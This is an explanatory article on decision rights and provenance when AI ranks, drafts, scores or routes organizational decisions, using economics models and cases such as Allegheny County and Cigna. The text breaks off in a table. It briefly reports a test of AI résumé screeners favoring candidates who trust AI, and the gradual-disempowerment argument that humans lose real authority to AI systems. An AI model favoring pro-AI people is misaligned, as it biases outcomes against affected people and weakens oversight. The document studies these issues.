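# Decision rights and decision provenance in organizations that use AI

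## What is a decision right, and what changes when AI prepares the decision?

A decision right is the recognized authority to make a given kind of decision for an organization, such as approving a loan, hiring a candidate, setting a price or refusing a claim. Economists and management scholars use the term when they study how firms and public bodies divide up choices that no single person could make alone. Decision provenance is the record of the inputs, steps, systems and people that produced a particular decision, and of what followed from it. Both matter when an organization uses artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare its decisions. A manager may hold the right to decide and may sign at the end, after software has already picked the cases she sees, put them in order and summarized each one. To find out who determined the outcome, an investigator needs to know both who had the right to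 decide and how the decision was made.

The question matters most for consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect someone's money, work, health, liberty or rights, or the organization itself.

### Formal and real authority

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. By "right" they mean that the holder's decision will take effect, in the last resort because the state would enforce it. They do not imply moral approval. Employees usually hold limited rights. For example, a factory may let an operator run and maintain a machine, but not sell it and keep the money. Organizations assign these rights through job descriptions, budgets and committee seats, and also informally, through something like an internal common law. Informal assignment matters here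 because an organization can start relying on an AI system's shortlist without anyone amending a job description.

Jensen and Meckling argue that organizations distribute decision rights because knowledge is hard to transfer. An organization can bring the knowledge to the person who holds the right to decide, or give that right to the person who has the knowledge. Technology can support either approach. In their examples from the 1980s, Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed store data to direct its shops from headquarters, sometimes hour by hour, while J.C. Penney used closed-circuit television to let local managers choose their own stock.

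Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not transfer the physics. By that test, an AI tool that condenses a forty-page file into a paragraph may not transfer the file's knowledge to whoever holds the decision right. They also warn that aggregation can lose information. A planner who adds up the logs in scattered woodpiles knows the total but not where the wood is, and a manager who reads a single AI-generated score for a job candidate is in much the same position.

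Someone can therefore hold the right to decide without controlling what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. They observe that shareholders formally control a board but top executives may dominate it, and that those executives often rubber-stamp projects the divisions propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she tends not to when the subordinate knows far more than she does and their aims do not conflict too much. In Aghion and Tirole's formal model, real authority comes from this information gap, which widens when the superior has too many files and too little time.

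Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, who have careers and private interests to protect. An AI system has no career, so part of their theory does not apply to it, but the part about information does. A manager who has one afternoon to review 300 files and endorses whatever the software recommends keeps all her formal authority but loses much of her real authority, whether or not the software has interests of its own.

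### Four steps in a decision

It helps to cut the decision into pieces. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why so many organizations survive even though the people who run them do not bear most of the gains and losses from their own decisions. Their answer turns on who performs which of four steps:

- initiation, generating proposals;
- ratification, choosing which proposals go ahead;
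- implementation, carrying out the chosen proposals;
- monitoring, measuring how the decision makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". In their theory, organizations keep managers in check by ensuring that no individual has exclusive management and control rights over the same decision. For example, the engineer who proposes a new plant does not also approve the money for it.

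AI can take over initiation while ratification stays with a person. For example, a lender's system proposes loan terms and a credit officer approves them. Formally, this is the separation that Fama and Jensen describe, and it even looks cleaner than the human version because the system has no social ties to the officer. But Fama and Jensen expect an organization to place control with people who have relevant knowledge. If everything the credit officer knows about the borrower came from the system that made the proposal, her approval is not an independent check. Whoever initiates also controls which cases are considered, since a ratifier chooses only among the proposals that arrive, and a case that nobody proposes is never judged on its merits. Political scientists study this power as agenda-setting.

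AI also changes monitoring. In Fama and Jensen's scheme, monitoring works partly through rewards, which give a human proposer a reason to be careful. An organization can correct, restrict or replace an AI system, but it cannot use a bonus to give the system the same reason to be careful.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian et al., 2026), a briefing from MIT CISR, a research center at MIT's business school, divides decisions differently, into framing (defining the problem and what counts as success), acting, and learning from the result. Framing is a useful addition because someone has to set the criteria before any proposal exists. "Acting" is less helpful here because it covers both recommending an action and authorizing it. A company could let its software gradually move from recommending to authorizing, and the software's role would still be classified as "acting". The briefing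 draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies, so it is better evidence of how executives describe the division of labor than of how the division works in daily use.

### An invented grants office

In an invented example, a grants office receives 1,000 applications. An AI system ranks all of them, and staff open only the top 200. The system then drafts an assessment of each of these, recommending 110 for funding and 90 for refusal. A panel goes through the drafts, reverses 10 of the "fund" recommendations and funds 100 applications. The office refuses the 800 applications that staff did not open in one signed list.

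| Applications | What the AI system produced | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | High rank, draft recommending funding | Panel agreed | Funded |
| 10 | High rank, draft recommending funding | Panel reversed the recommendation | Refused |
| 90 | High rank, draft recommending refusal | Panel agreed | Refused |
| 800 | Low rank, no draft | Nobody opened the application; one signed list | Refused |

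People keep formal authority over all 1,000 outcomes, because every outcome has a human signature behind it. Real authority is harder to determine from the table. The ten reversals are overrides, meaning recorded departures by a person from the AI system's recommendation, and they show that the panel could reject a draft and sometimes did. The 190 agreements could have come from a panel that read every application closely or from one that skimmed. No one looked at the remaining 800 applications individually, but people may well have chosen the ranking criteria and the cut-off at 200, in which case they had some control at an earlier stage.

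### Who supplies the premises

A panel that reads every draft carefully may still not control the outcome. The political scientist Herbert Simon explained why in *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, as *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) recounts. He treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, which are the facts, options, criteria and summaries that the decider takes as given. Some premises are factual (the applicant has a staff of twelve) and others concern value (small organizations deserve priority). Nobody has time to establish them all, so deciders accept most of them from colleagues, files and rules. Whoever supplies a premise therefore shapes the decision, even without holding the right to make it or giving anyone an order.

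This differs from authority as Simon defined it in 1951 (quoted by Aghion and Tirole), where the boss selects an action and the worker accepts it, within limits. Unlike orders, which go down the hierarchy, premises can go up it from a clerk to a director, who may never notice that the clerk has influenced her.

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon described one way this happens, which they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The next reader doesn't see the doubts that person had, has little means of checking the inferences, and must decide how far to trust the source. An organization could not function if every reader received every raw file, but the person who does the absorbing gains influence over what later readers conclude.

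An AI summary does both of these things at once. Suppose that one of the grants office's drafts contains the sentence "The applicant has not managed an award of this size before." The application does mention a larger award, on page 31, but under the organization's former name. The software has inferred that the two names belong to different organizations, and the draft gives the panel no sign that this inference is shaky. The panel then correctly applies its own standard, that untested applicants should start with smaller grants, and refuses the application. Nobody overruled the panel, but its members based their judgment on a false factual premise that they had no reason to doubt. The draft also carries value premises, since a summary that covers track record and leaves out local need implies that track record matters more.

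Human assistants write bad summaries too, but a panel member can ask an assistant what was on page 31. If the office asks an AI system the same question, the answer is new output that may not reflect how the system produced the summary. A single system may also repeat the same misreading in all 200 drafts, whereas twenty assistants would tend to make different mistakes.

However, an organization can choose how much uncertainty its software absorbs. A draft that cites a page for each claim and flags the claims that rest on a guess gives the reader much of the evidence along with the conclusion. James Alan Miller, an editor at the trade publisher TechTarget, wants companies to keep the evidence available, the AI system's output, any uncertainty it flagged, and what the reviewer saw. His main example is hiring, where software can now interview a candidate, transcribe the answers and summarize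 them, so the hiring manager who makes the final decision may see only the summary.

### Five places where AI can enter

The label "AI-assisted" is too coarse because an AI system can draft, score, rank, route or act, and each of these leaves a different amount for a person to decide.

Drafting means writing the text of an assessment, letter or recommendation that a person can then edit. The draft influences the decision through its premises and wording, but the reader can at least disagree with specific sentences. A panel member who thinks to look can check page 31.

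A score is a number or grade for a single case, such as a candidate's recorded interview. It leaves out nearly all the uncertainty in the underlying material, so the reader has less to argue with. A recruiter can object to the claim that a candidate "gave vague answers about teamwork" much more easily than to a score of 61 out of 100.

Ranking orders cases against one another, so each case's position depends on the others. An unchanged application can drop from 190th to 210th because twenty better ones came in. If staff have time to read only 200, that drop means nobody reads it. In the grants office, 800 applications went unopened solely because of their rank.

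Routing sends a case to a particular queue, team or reviewer. It can determine who holds the decision right for the case, how long the case waits and which checks it goes through. For example, a fraud team asks different questions about a claim than the staff who handle the ordinary queue. Routing is easy to overlook because the system does not judge the case on its merits.

The remaining possibility is that the AI system acts, carrying out the decision without a person approving it beforehand. Software that does this through other software tools is usually called an AI agent. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company and the main example in the briefing by Sebastian and co-authors, was running more than fifty agents in early 2026. The company considered letting agents upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets for them, and concluded that it could automate these tasks with clear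 guardrails. One absolute limit was that the company must never get a customer's price wrong.

Some arrangements are looser. Audrey Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes two experimental businesses set up by the startup Andon Labs, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. AI agents ran both, handling prices, stock and suppliers, and even interviewing and choosing staff. The café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed, and the shop's agent struggled to fit its prices to demand. Duet, who heads data and AI innovation at the World Economic Forum's AI center, concludes that organizations must supply from outside the restraint that employees bring with them. She recommends a written record of which actions an agent may take, in which contexts and under whose oversight. That record is a framework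 from the Forum's own program, and two experimental businesses are thin evidence for or against it. The idea still fits Fama and Jensen's steps. When an agent acts, ratification can happen earlier, with a person approving a class of actions in advance instead of each action in turn. The quality of that approval then depends on how well the person foresaw the cases.

One workflow can combine several of these. The grants office ranks everything and drafts for a fifth of it. For the rest, a signature on a list is the only step between ranking and acting.

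### Why anyone wants to know

Liability is the most obvious reason to have a person sign a decision. A rejected applicant, a regulator or a court will ask who decided, and the signature identifies someone. But it doesn't show whether that person saw the case or could have changed the result.

Error correction is at least as good a reason, and it applies even if nobody sues. Suppose the grants office learns that it refused an excellent application. If the ranking system put it 640th because it could not read a scanned budget, extra training for the panel won't help, since the panel never had the file. If the draft confused two names for one organization, the office needs to check drafts against sources. If the panel had the right facts and judged badly, the software was not the problem. The refusal letter would be the same in all three cases. Miller makes a similar point about hiring, that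 an employer who cannot reconstruct how a decision was made cannot easily tell whether the process is fair or even working.

The most ambitious reason comes from research on the long-term risks of AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over economies, states and culture without any AI system seizing power and without anyone choosing to give that influence up. People influence all three deliberately, by voting or deciding what to buy, but also because all three depend on human labor and thought. AI weakens this second source of influence. A company whose competitors let software choose suppliers and investments will fall behind if it insists on close human oversight, so it delegates as well, and each step looks sensible to the manager who takes it. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine politicians who ostensibly make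 the decisions but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the politicians would keep formal authority but lose real authority.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track several warning signs, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. They do not measure this fraction themselves, and they leave open how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

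*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the scenario is too mechanical because Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, quarrel about it and organize against it, so Jedlička finds a slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition implausible. This is a strong objection to the forecast of an irreversible loss across a whole civilization. It is much weaker against the claim that a single office can hand over real authority through a series of reasonable steps, which requires only a busy staff and a decent ranking tool. Opposition also depends on people noticing that there is something to oppose. If the 800 applicants at the bottom of the list receive an ordinary signed refusal, they have no particular reason to suspect that nobody opened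 their applications.

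## How can a system that only ranks or routes cases settle their outcome?

In the invented grants office, 800 applicants received a refusal although nobody had considered their applications and decided to reject them. Political scientists faced a similar problem long before software was used to rank cases. To find out who ran a town, researchers used to study the decisions it made and note whose side won. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) that this method misses every matter that never comes up for a decision. They argued that people can also exercise power by confining a community's decisions to "safe" issues, a practice they called nondecision-making.

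Bachrach and Baratz give the example of Springdale, a small town whose school administrators had serious grievances. The administrators knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept quiet and nobody voted against them. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from a council that debates a complaint and chooses to do nothing, because that council has made a decision.

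One objection is that a decision nobody made leaves nothing to observe. Bachrach and Baratz answered that a researcher can still find the grievance and the customs and rules that kept it off the agenda. But Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), thought that the concept of nondecisions had never become a useful tool of analysis, and that it mixed up matters somebody covertly suppresses with matters that drop out because of a general bias in how things work.

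Observation is easier when an office ranks with software and keeps the list, so that anyone with access can see who came 640th and open the file. Debnam's distinction still matters, because the remedy for a manager who quietly sets the criteria to keep out small charities differs from the remedy for a ranking system that cannot read scanned budgets.

Manipulation is the closest of Bachrach and Baratz's terms for the effect of a ranked list. In manipulation, people go along with little or no awareness that they are doing so, like a panel that takes the top 200 to be the whole field, though in that case there may be nobody manipulating the panel. The list does not have power in their sense, because power requires one party to give way out of fear of what the other will do to it.

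### Take it or leave it

Whoever controls the proposals can also steer someone who examines every case. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows this with a model of local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters say yes or no. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law fixes in advance. Nobody else can propose a budget, so voters may not get to vote on the one they like best. The model assumes that the official, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that will pass.

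The same logic works with one chooser. Suppose a reviewer in a customer-service department thinks a customer deserves a refund of $50, and she dislikes paying too much exactly as much as paying too little. Software proposes an amount. If she rejects it, the customer gets a standard $20 voucher. The voucher is $30 away from what she wants, so she will accept any proposal that is no further away than that, which means anything up to $80. Now suppose that someone has tuned the software to maximize customer ratings, and that a refund of $90 would do this best. She would reject $90, so the software's best proposal is $80, and she accepts it. (At exactly $80 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal count indifference as a yes.)

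In general, a chooser with an ideal of *c* and a fallback of *r* below it accepts anything up to 2*c* − *r*. The result therefore depends heavily on the fallback:

| If she rejects, the customer gets | Most she will accept | Refund when the proposer wants $90 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $90 |
| $20 | $80 | $80 |
| $40 | $60 | $60 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 |

The proposer obtains more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal point out that most voters can therefore be better off if the official may levy some tax without asking them, because spending then reverts to a higher level if they reject the proposal. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and voters approve a more expensive new bridge when the old one is in worse condition.

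A later change to Oregon's school funding rules provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often faced a very low or zero fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at or above the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

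Several conditions must hold for the model to describe a reviewer who can only accept an AI system's proposal or leave the default in place. She must be unable to enter $50 herself or ask for another proposal. She must find the default worse than the proposal, and someone else must control the default. Something must also pull the proposal away from what she wants. The people who configure the software may prefer large refunds, or a target such as customer ratings can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Finally, the proposer must have a rough estimate of how much she will tolerate. Romer and Rosenthal assume it does, but a system that learns from past acceptances could form this estimate through trial and error.

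Without the pull, the software proposes something close to $50, and her lack of alternatives costs her little. If she cannot judge the proposal at all, she may accept $95, and the model's prediction is too optimistic.

Romer and Rosenthal also considered only a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who can keep proposing and adapt each proposal to what has already passed. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many of the settings economists study, she gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial default. The result concerns bodies that vote, where each step can win over a different majority. A lone reviewer who understands her options never ends up worse off than with her original fallback, but a panel that votes on one AI proposal after another lacks that protection.

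### The ceiling that a shortlist sets

The customer-service reviewer sees every refund, but a shortlist removes cases before anyone looks at them. Suppose the grants panel would fund 100 of the 1,000 applications if it could read them all, and only 60 of those are in the software's top 200. Working from that shortlist, the panel can fund at most 60 of the applications it would have chosen. If it still gives out 100 grants, at least 40 will go to applications it would have rejected after reading all 1,000.

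The panel cannot raise this ceiling by reading the 200 more carefully, though careless reading can keep it well below the ceiling. If it recognizes only five out of every six favorites it sees, it funds 50 of them. Overrides do not change the ceiling either: a panel could reverse half of the drafts it receives, which would look like vigorous oversight, and the limit would still be 60.

The benefit of reading further down the list depends on where the ranking placed the 40 missing favorites. If they are spread evenly among the 800 unopened applications, reading another 100 will turn up about five of them. If they are just below the cut-off, reading the same number could turn up most of them. The office cannot tell which is true from the shortlist alone.

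### Who sees a case, and how soon

Routing leaves every case open to a decision, but the choice of reviewer can matter as much as the merits. If two reviewers work from similar piles and one approves seven claims in ten while the other approves four, software that sends a claim to the stricter reviewer cuts its chance of approval by more than 40% without assessing the claim. Random assignment would give every claimant the same risk of getting the stricter reviewer, but a routing rule can concentrate that risk on one type of claimant, such as people who apply on paper.

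Waiting can have the same effect as refusal. Suppose an office receives 110 cases a day and can handle 100. If staff take cases in order of arrival, everyone's wait slowly grows. If they always take the highest score first, most people get an answer the same day, but newer cases keep going ahead of each day's ten or so lowest-scoring ones, which staff may never reach. TechTarget notes that candidates for warehouse, shop and restaurant jobs may move on if hiring drags. A low place in the queue can therefore end an application without anyone rejecting it.

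Routing can also change the approval chain, the people who must agree before a decision takes effect. One county's child-welfare hotline did this based on a score, and the results are unusually well documented.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each one, meaning send a social worker to the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk-assessment tool. For most calls it shows a score from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier child-welfare contact, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioral health. When the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

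De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analyzed 11,802 referrals using data from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the county must investigate by law. Workers screened in about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has resources for. But they chose different cases, which the overall rate does not show. Among calls risky enough to qualify for the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

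A technical fault then created a test that researchers could not ethically have arranged. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed some incorrect scores. Most errors were small, but some were large. De-Arteaga and her colleagues recalculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

Workers largely did not follow the wrong scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They screened in 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They screened in calls that should have carried the label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except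 at the very top of the scale.

They could do this partly because they still had the call and the underlying records, which recorded the family's history correctly. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think both facts mattered but could not vary either one to test this, and they ask whether workers hired after 2016 would do as well.

The "correct" score in this study is the one the tool should have displayed, not the true risk to a child. Workers and the tool used the same records, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Even so, the study is good evidence that experienced staff can keep real authority over cases that software has scored. It is much weaker evidence about shortlists, because the county's workers handled every call and the tool never removed one from view.

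### Five résumés in four minutes

People do much worse when they have little time and little other information. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 participants recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Names and club memberships indicated that two candidates were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Separate raters had judged the work histories of those four candidates to be about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

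The researchers scripted the "AI" recommendations themselves. Some were balanced, some favored one group about as strongly as real language models do, and some endorsed every candidate from one group and none from the other. For high-status jobs, the estimated results were:

| Recommendations shown | Chance of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favoring White candidates | 75% |
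| Moderately favoring non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the rates at which it recommended each group. A low opinion of the software did little to reduce its influence. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as low quality were still 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates when the software recommended only non-White ones.

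The 90% figure comes from an experiment in which the candidates were equally qualified by design, so participants gave up nothing by following the software, and its recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. When the software endorsed both White candidates, anyone who accepted both suggestions automatically chose a White majority. Participants were also not professional recruiters, and no one's job depended on their choices. The experiment shows how strongly a recommendation can tip close calls under time pressure, but not that recruiters would follow software in choosing a clearly worse candidate.

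*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings commentary on the experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. The Allegheny results suggest, more narrowly, that such rules fail when the human has four minutes and no independent information about the case. A call worker who can open the records is in a much stronger position to judge the case than someone comparing five résumés under a time limit.

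A summary narrows a hiring manager's view further, because it can replace the résumé. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how the evaluative wording of AI résumé summaries shifts with the candidate's name. In one pair, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for the same senior science job, one summary mentions project management, system implementation and a fit with an "innovative environment", while the other mentions user consultation and a fit with "communicative aspects" of the role. On a scale of how much agency the wording conveys, the summaries scored 0.97 and 0.06. This pair was chosen for its large gap, which partly reflects the scale, since the differences in phrasing are fairly modest. Still, a hiring manager who reads only the second summary can't know that it might have mentioned project management if the candidate had a different name.

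### Human queues have agendas too

No office with more work than staff reads everything, so it is fair to compare a ranking with the alternatives. Before it bought ranking software, the grants office might have opened applications in order of arrival, or asked a clerk to weed out the weak ones in an afternoon. If arrival time is unrelated to quality, the first 200 applications would contain about 20 of the panel's 100 favorites. A ranking that finds 60 misses 40, but it finds three times as many as reading in order of arrival would. A knowledgeable clerk might do better than the ranking, or might favor names she recognized.

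Allegheny County offers some evidence that a score can identify cases that people miss. The county's systems hold hundreds of pieces of data for a referral, more than a worker can easily use systematically during each call. Before the county introduced the score, 18% of investigated referrals led to a new case for the family, and another 19% were connected to a case already open. Afterwards, the figures rose to 21% and 23%. The county investigated about the same share of calls in both periods, so it probably missed fewer families who needed help, if the mix of calls and the social workers' standards stayed the same.

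The people who choose the ranking criteria keep some control, but the software may also reward traits that nobody meant it to reward. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes a test for this. A language model minimally rewrites the self-introductions in 566 real résumés that don't mention AI, producing one version that expresses trust in AI and another that expresses caution, without changing the candidates' qualifications. The cautious versions discuss verification and human oversight in a professional tone, so that they don't make the candidate seem unreasonable. The test then measures which version an AI screener prefers. An employer could run the same kind of test for any trait it does not want to reward, such as an expensive hobby, before using the software to rank applicants.

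Even if the software is better than a clerk on average, its mistakes can spread further. If fifty funders use the same ranking system, the same applicant may come near the bottom of all fifty lists.

### Errors in files that nobody opened

The comparison between software and clerks depends on what is in the unopened pile, about which an organization has the least information. The grants office can track how its funded projects turn out, and it has a reader's reasons for the applications its panel read and refused. For the 800 applications nobody opened, it has only a rank and a form letter. Its override rate is based entirely on the 200 that someone opened, so the ranking can be flawed even if the record of human review is excellent.

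The office can also reinforce the problem by retraining its software on the panel's decisions. The new data contain only applications that the old version ranked highly, so they can't reveal whether the panel would have liked a kind of application that the old version always ranked low.

The most direct remedy is to read a random sample from below the cut-off. Suppose the office draws 80 of the 800 and the panel finds that four of them belong among its 100 favorites. That 5% rate suggests about 40 in the whole pile, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to nearly 100. If the office does this over four similar rounds and finds 16 in 320, the plausible range per round narrows to roughly 23 to 64. Finding none in a sample of 80 would be reassuring, but up to about 30 favorites could still be in the pile.

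The panel should not know which files were sampled from below the cut-off, so the software has to draft assessments for those too. The sample should extend to the bottom of the list, because reading only ranks 201 to 300 would find near misses but not the application with the scanned budget at 640th. An applicant whom the panel discovers this way should be able to win a grant. Otherwise the office would learn from its mistake without correcting it for the applicant. Reading 80 more files adds 40% to the panel's work. An office that can't take on the extra work could instead give up some of the places at the bottom of its shortlist.

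If the panel always reads from rank 1 downwards, nobody can tell whether the top applications succeed because they are better or because the panel reached them while it was fresh and still had money to award. Shuffling the 200 applications separates these two explanations, because similar applications then come up at different times. Where cases wait in a queue, staff can set aside part of each day for the oldest ones, whatever their score.

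Readers can also write down a provisional grade for a case before they see the software's score, then record any change. Neither the Allegheny study nor the résumé experiment tested this, so its main support is the advantage that call workers seem to have gained from knowing how to judge a case without a score. Grading first does little on its own to reduce the influence of a shortlist, because a reader who knows that only the top 200 files reach her desk already knows that the software ranked each one highly. Mixing in unmarked files from below the cut-off weakens that signal.

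## Does a person's approval show that the person decided?

An approval shows that someone with the right to decide let an outcome stand. Whether she also determined the outcome depends on what she knew when she approved it and what else she could have done.

### When the superior signs and the subordinate decides

Aghion and Tirole turned this distinction into a model with probabilities. A superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. They have at least three candidate projects, which look identical until someone investigates. The superior's investigation succeeds with probability *E*, in which case she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate's investigation succeeds with probability *e*. She holds the formal authority, so there are three possible results:

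- With probability *E*, she knows the payoffs and picks the project she prefers, whatever he proposes.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only he knows them. He proposes his favorite and she approves it.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows them, and nothing goes ahead.

If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, these come to 10%, 81% and 9%. She approves every project that goes ahead, but his proposal determines the choice in nearly nine in ten of them.

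She has good reason to approve his favorite. She can expect it to earn some fraction α of what her own favorite would earn, which is better than doing nothing, and if she picked blindly she might choose a project that loses money. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence between the two people. It is close to 1 when his favorite usually suits her too.

The same reasoning applies to how hard she investigates. If her favorite project is worth *B*, she gets *B* when she knows the payoffs and α*eB* on average when she relies on him. A successful investigation therefore gains her the difference, (1 − α*e*)*B*. If α and *e* are both 0.9, that gain is 19% of *B*. If better software raises both to 0.98, it is only about 4%. So as the software improves, a sensible reviewer checks less and loses control.

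An AI system that prepares recommendations resembles the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model in that it goes through material the reviewer hasn't read and makes proposals she can overrule. But their subordinate investigates less when he expects his superior to interfere, so a superior who checks everything gets worse proposals. They conclude that the best-run organization always overloads its superiors to some degree, because a superior who is too busy to interfere gives subordinates a reason to take initiative. Software processes an application the same way whether or not a reviewer later reverses the result, so this argument for overload doesn't apply to it, and the only remaining benefit is the saving in staff time.

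The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it. If a system writes a fluent draft for every file, including the ones it could not read properly, something always goes ahead. If the reviewer cannot tell those drafts from the others, the system's proposal prevails in 90% of cases instead of 81%, and one in ten of those proposals has no basis.

Finally, people usually know some of the facts of a case, whereas the model requires them to know everything or nothing. A panel member may, for example, have read a draft and glanced at the budget. The probabilities are best used for reasoning about control, since no office could measure its own *E* directly.

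### 108 seconds a draft

Suppose a member of the grants panel has six hours to review the 200 drafts, or 108 seconds for each. Reading a 400-word draft at 250 words a minute takes 96 seconds, which leaves 12 seconds to look anything up in the application.

She can divide her time unevenly. If she spends one minute on each of 180 drafts, she has three hours left for the other 20, or nine minutes each, which is probably enough to find the larger award on page 31. But she has to choose those 20 based on the drafts, and a confidently worded draft that contains a mistake gives her no reason to choose it.

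Deadlines make approval weaker evidence that the person decided. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where delay is harmful, the superior spends less time investigating more urgent decisions, and she approves without checking if the subordinate's preferences are likely enough to match hers. Aghion and Tirole also note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the documents are finished usually have to rubber-stamp them.

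Doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent too little time on each case to read it. ProPublica, drawing on corporate documents and interviews with former Cigna officials, reported that the company had built a system that let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months, doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 50,000 hours they would have taken at ten minutes per file.

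Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons, and the doctor is supposed to look at the patient's records. In clear-cut cases, one could reasonably argue that whoever chose the criteria for rejecting claims had already made the medical judgment, and that opening each file would add nothing. On that view, whoever chose the criteria made 300,000 decisions and the doctors who signed the rejections made almost none. But if a patient's file contained a good reason for an exception, nobody decided whether to make one.

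### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Even reviewers who know enough to object may accept if objecting is more trouble. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office says the tool applies "business rules" that include or exclude records and recommends which immigration action officials could consider next, so that they spend time on casework instead of searching for the next case. A decision notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes this description.

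The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group raised both points in a complaint to the ICO in August 2025. According to the group's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the GPS tags that some migrants must wear. Reviewers can only accept or reject that tool's recommendation, and an automatically generated "harm score" determines how long someone stays on a tag.

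Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who reverses a decision only when the loss from letting it stand is greater than the cost of reversing it. Suppose an IPIC official handles 60 recommendations a day, disagrees with 12 and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all 12 takes an extra hour. If she has a backlog, she may approve the ones she thinks are only slightly wrong.

According to Eastern Eye, the government says that the system makes the work more efficient and that a human official reviews each recommendation. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Home Office said of its AI tools more generally that AI does not replace human decisions. Neither statement contradicts Privacy International's point, because an official can review every recommendation and still accept more of them than she would if accepting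 and rejecting took the same effort.

An organization can have an innocent reason to make officials explain only their rejections, because whoever maintains the rules learns most from the cases that officials think the rules got wrong. Extra effort also does not always deter people. Allegheny County's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline "mandatory" investigations, and still declined about a third of them. The Home Office documents show that accepting a recommendation is easier than rejecting it, but measuring how much this affects officials' decisions would require acceptance rates, ideally from before and after a change to the form.

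### Code that nobody comments on

Software companies have better data on approvals than most organizations because their tools record each proposal, comment and approval. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

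| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
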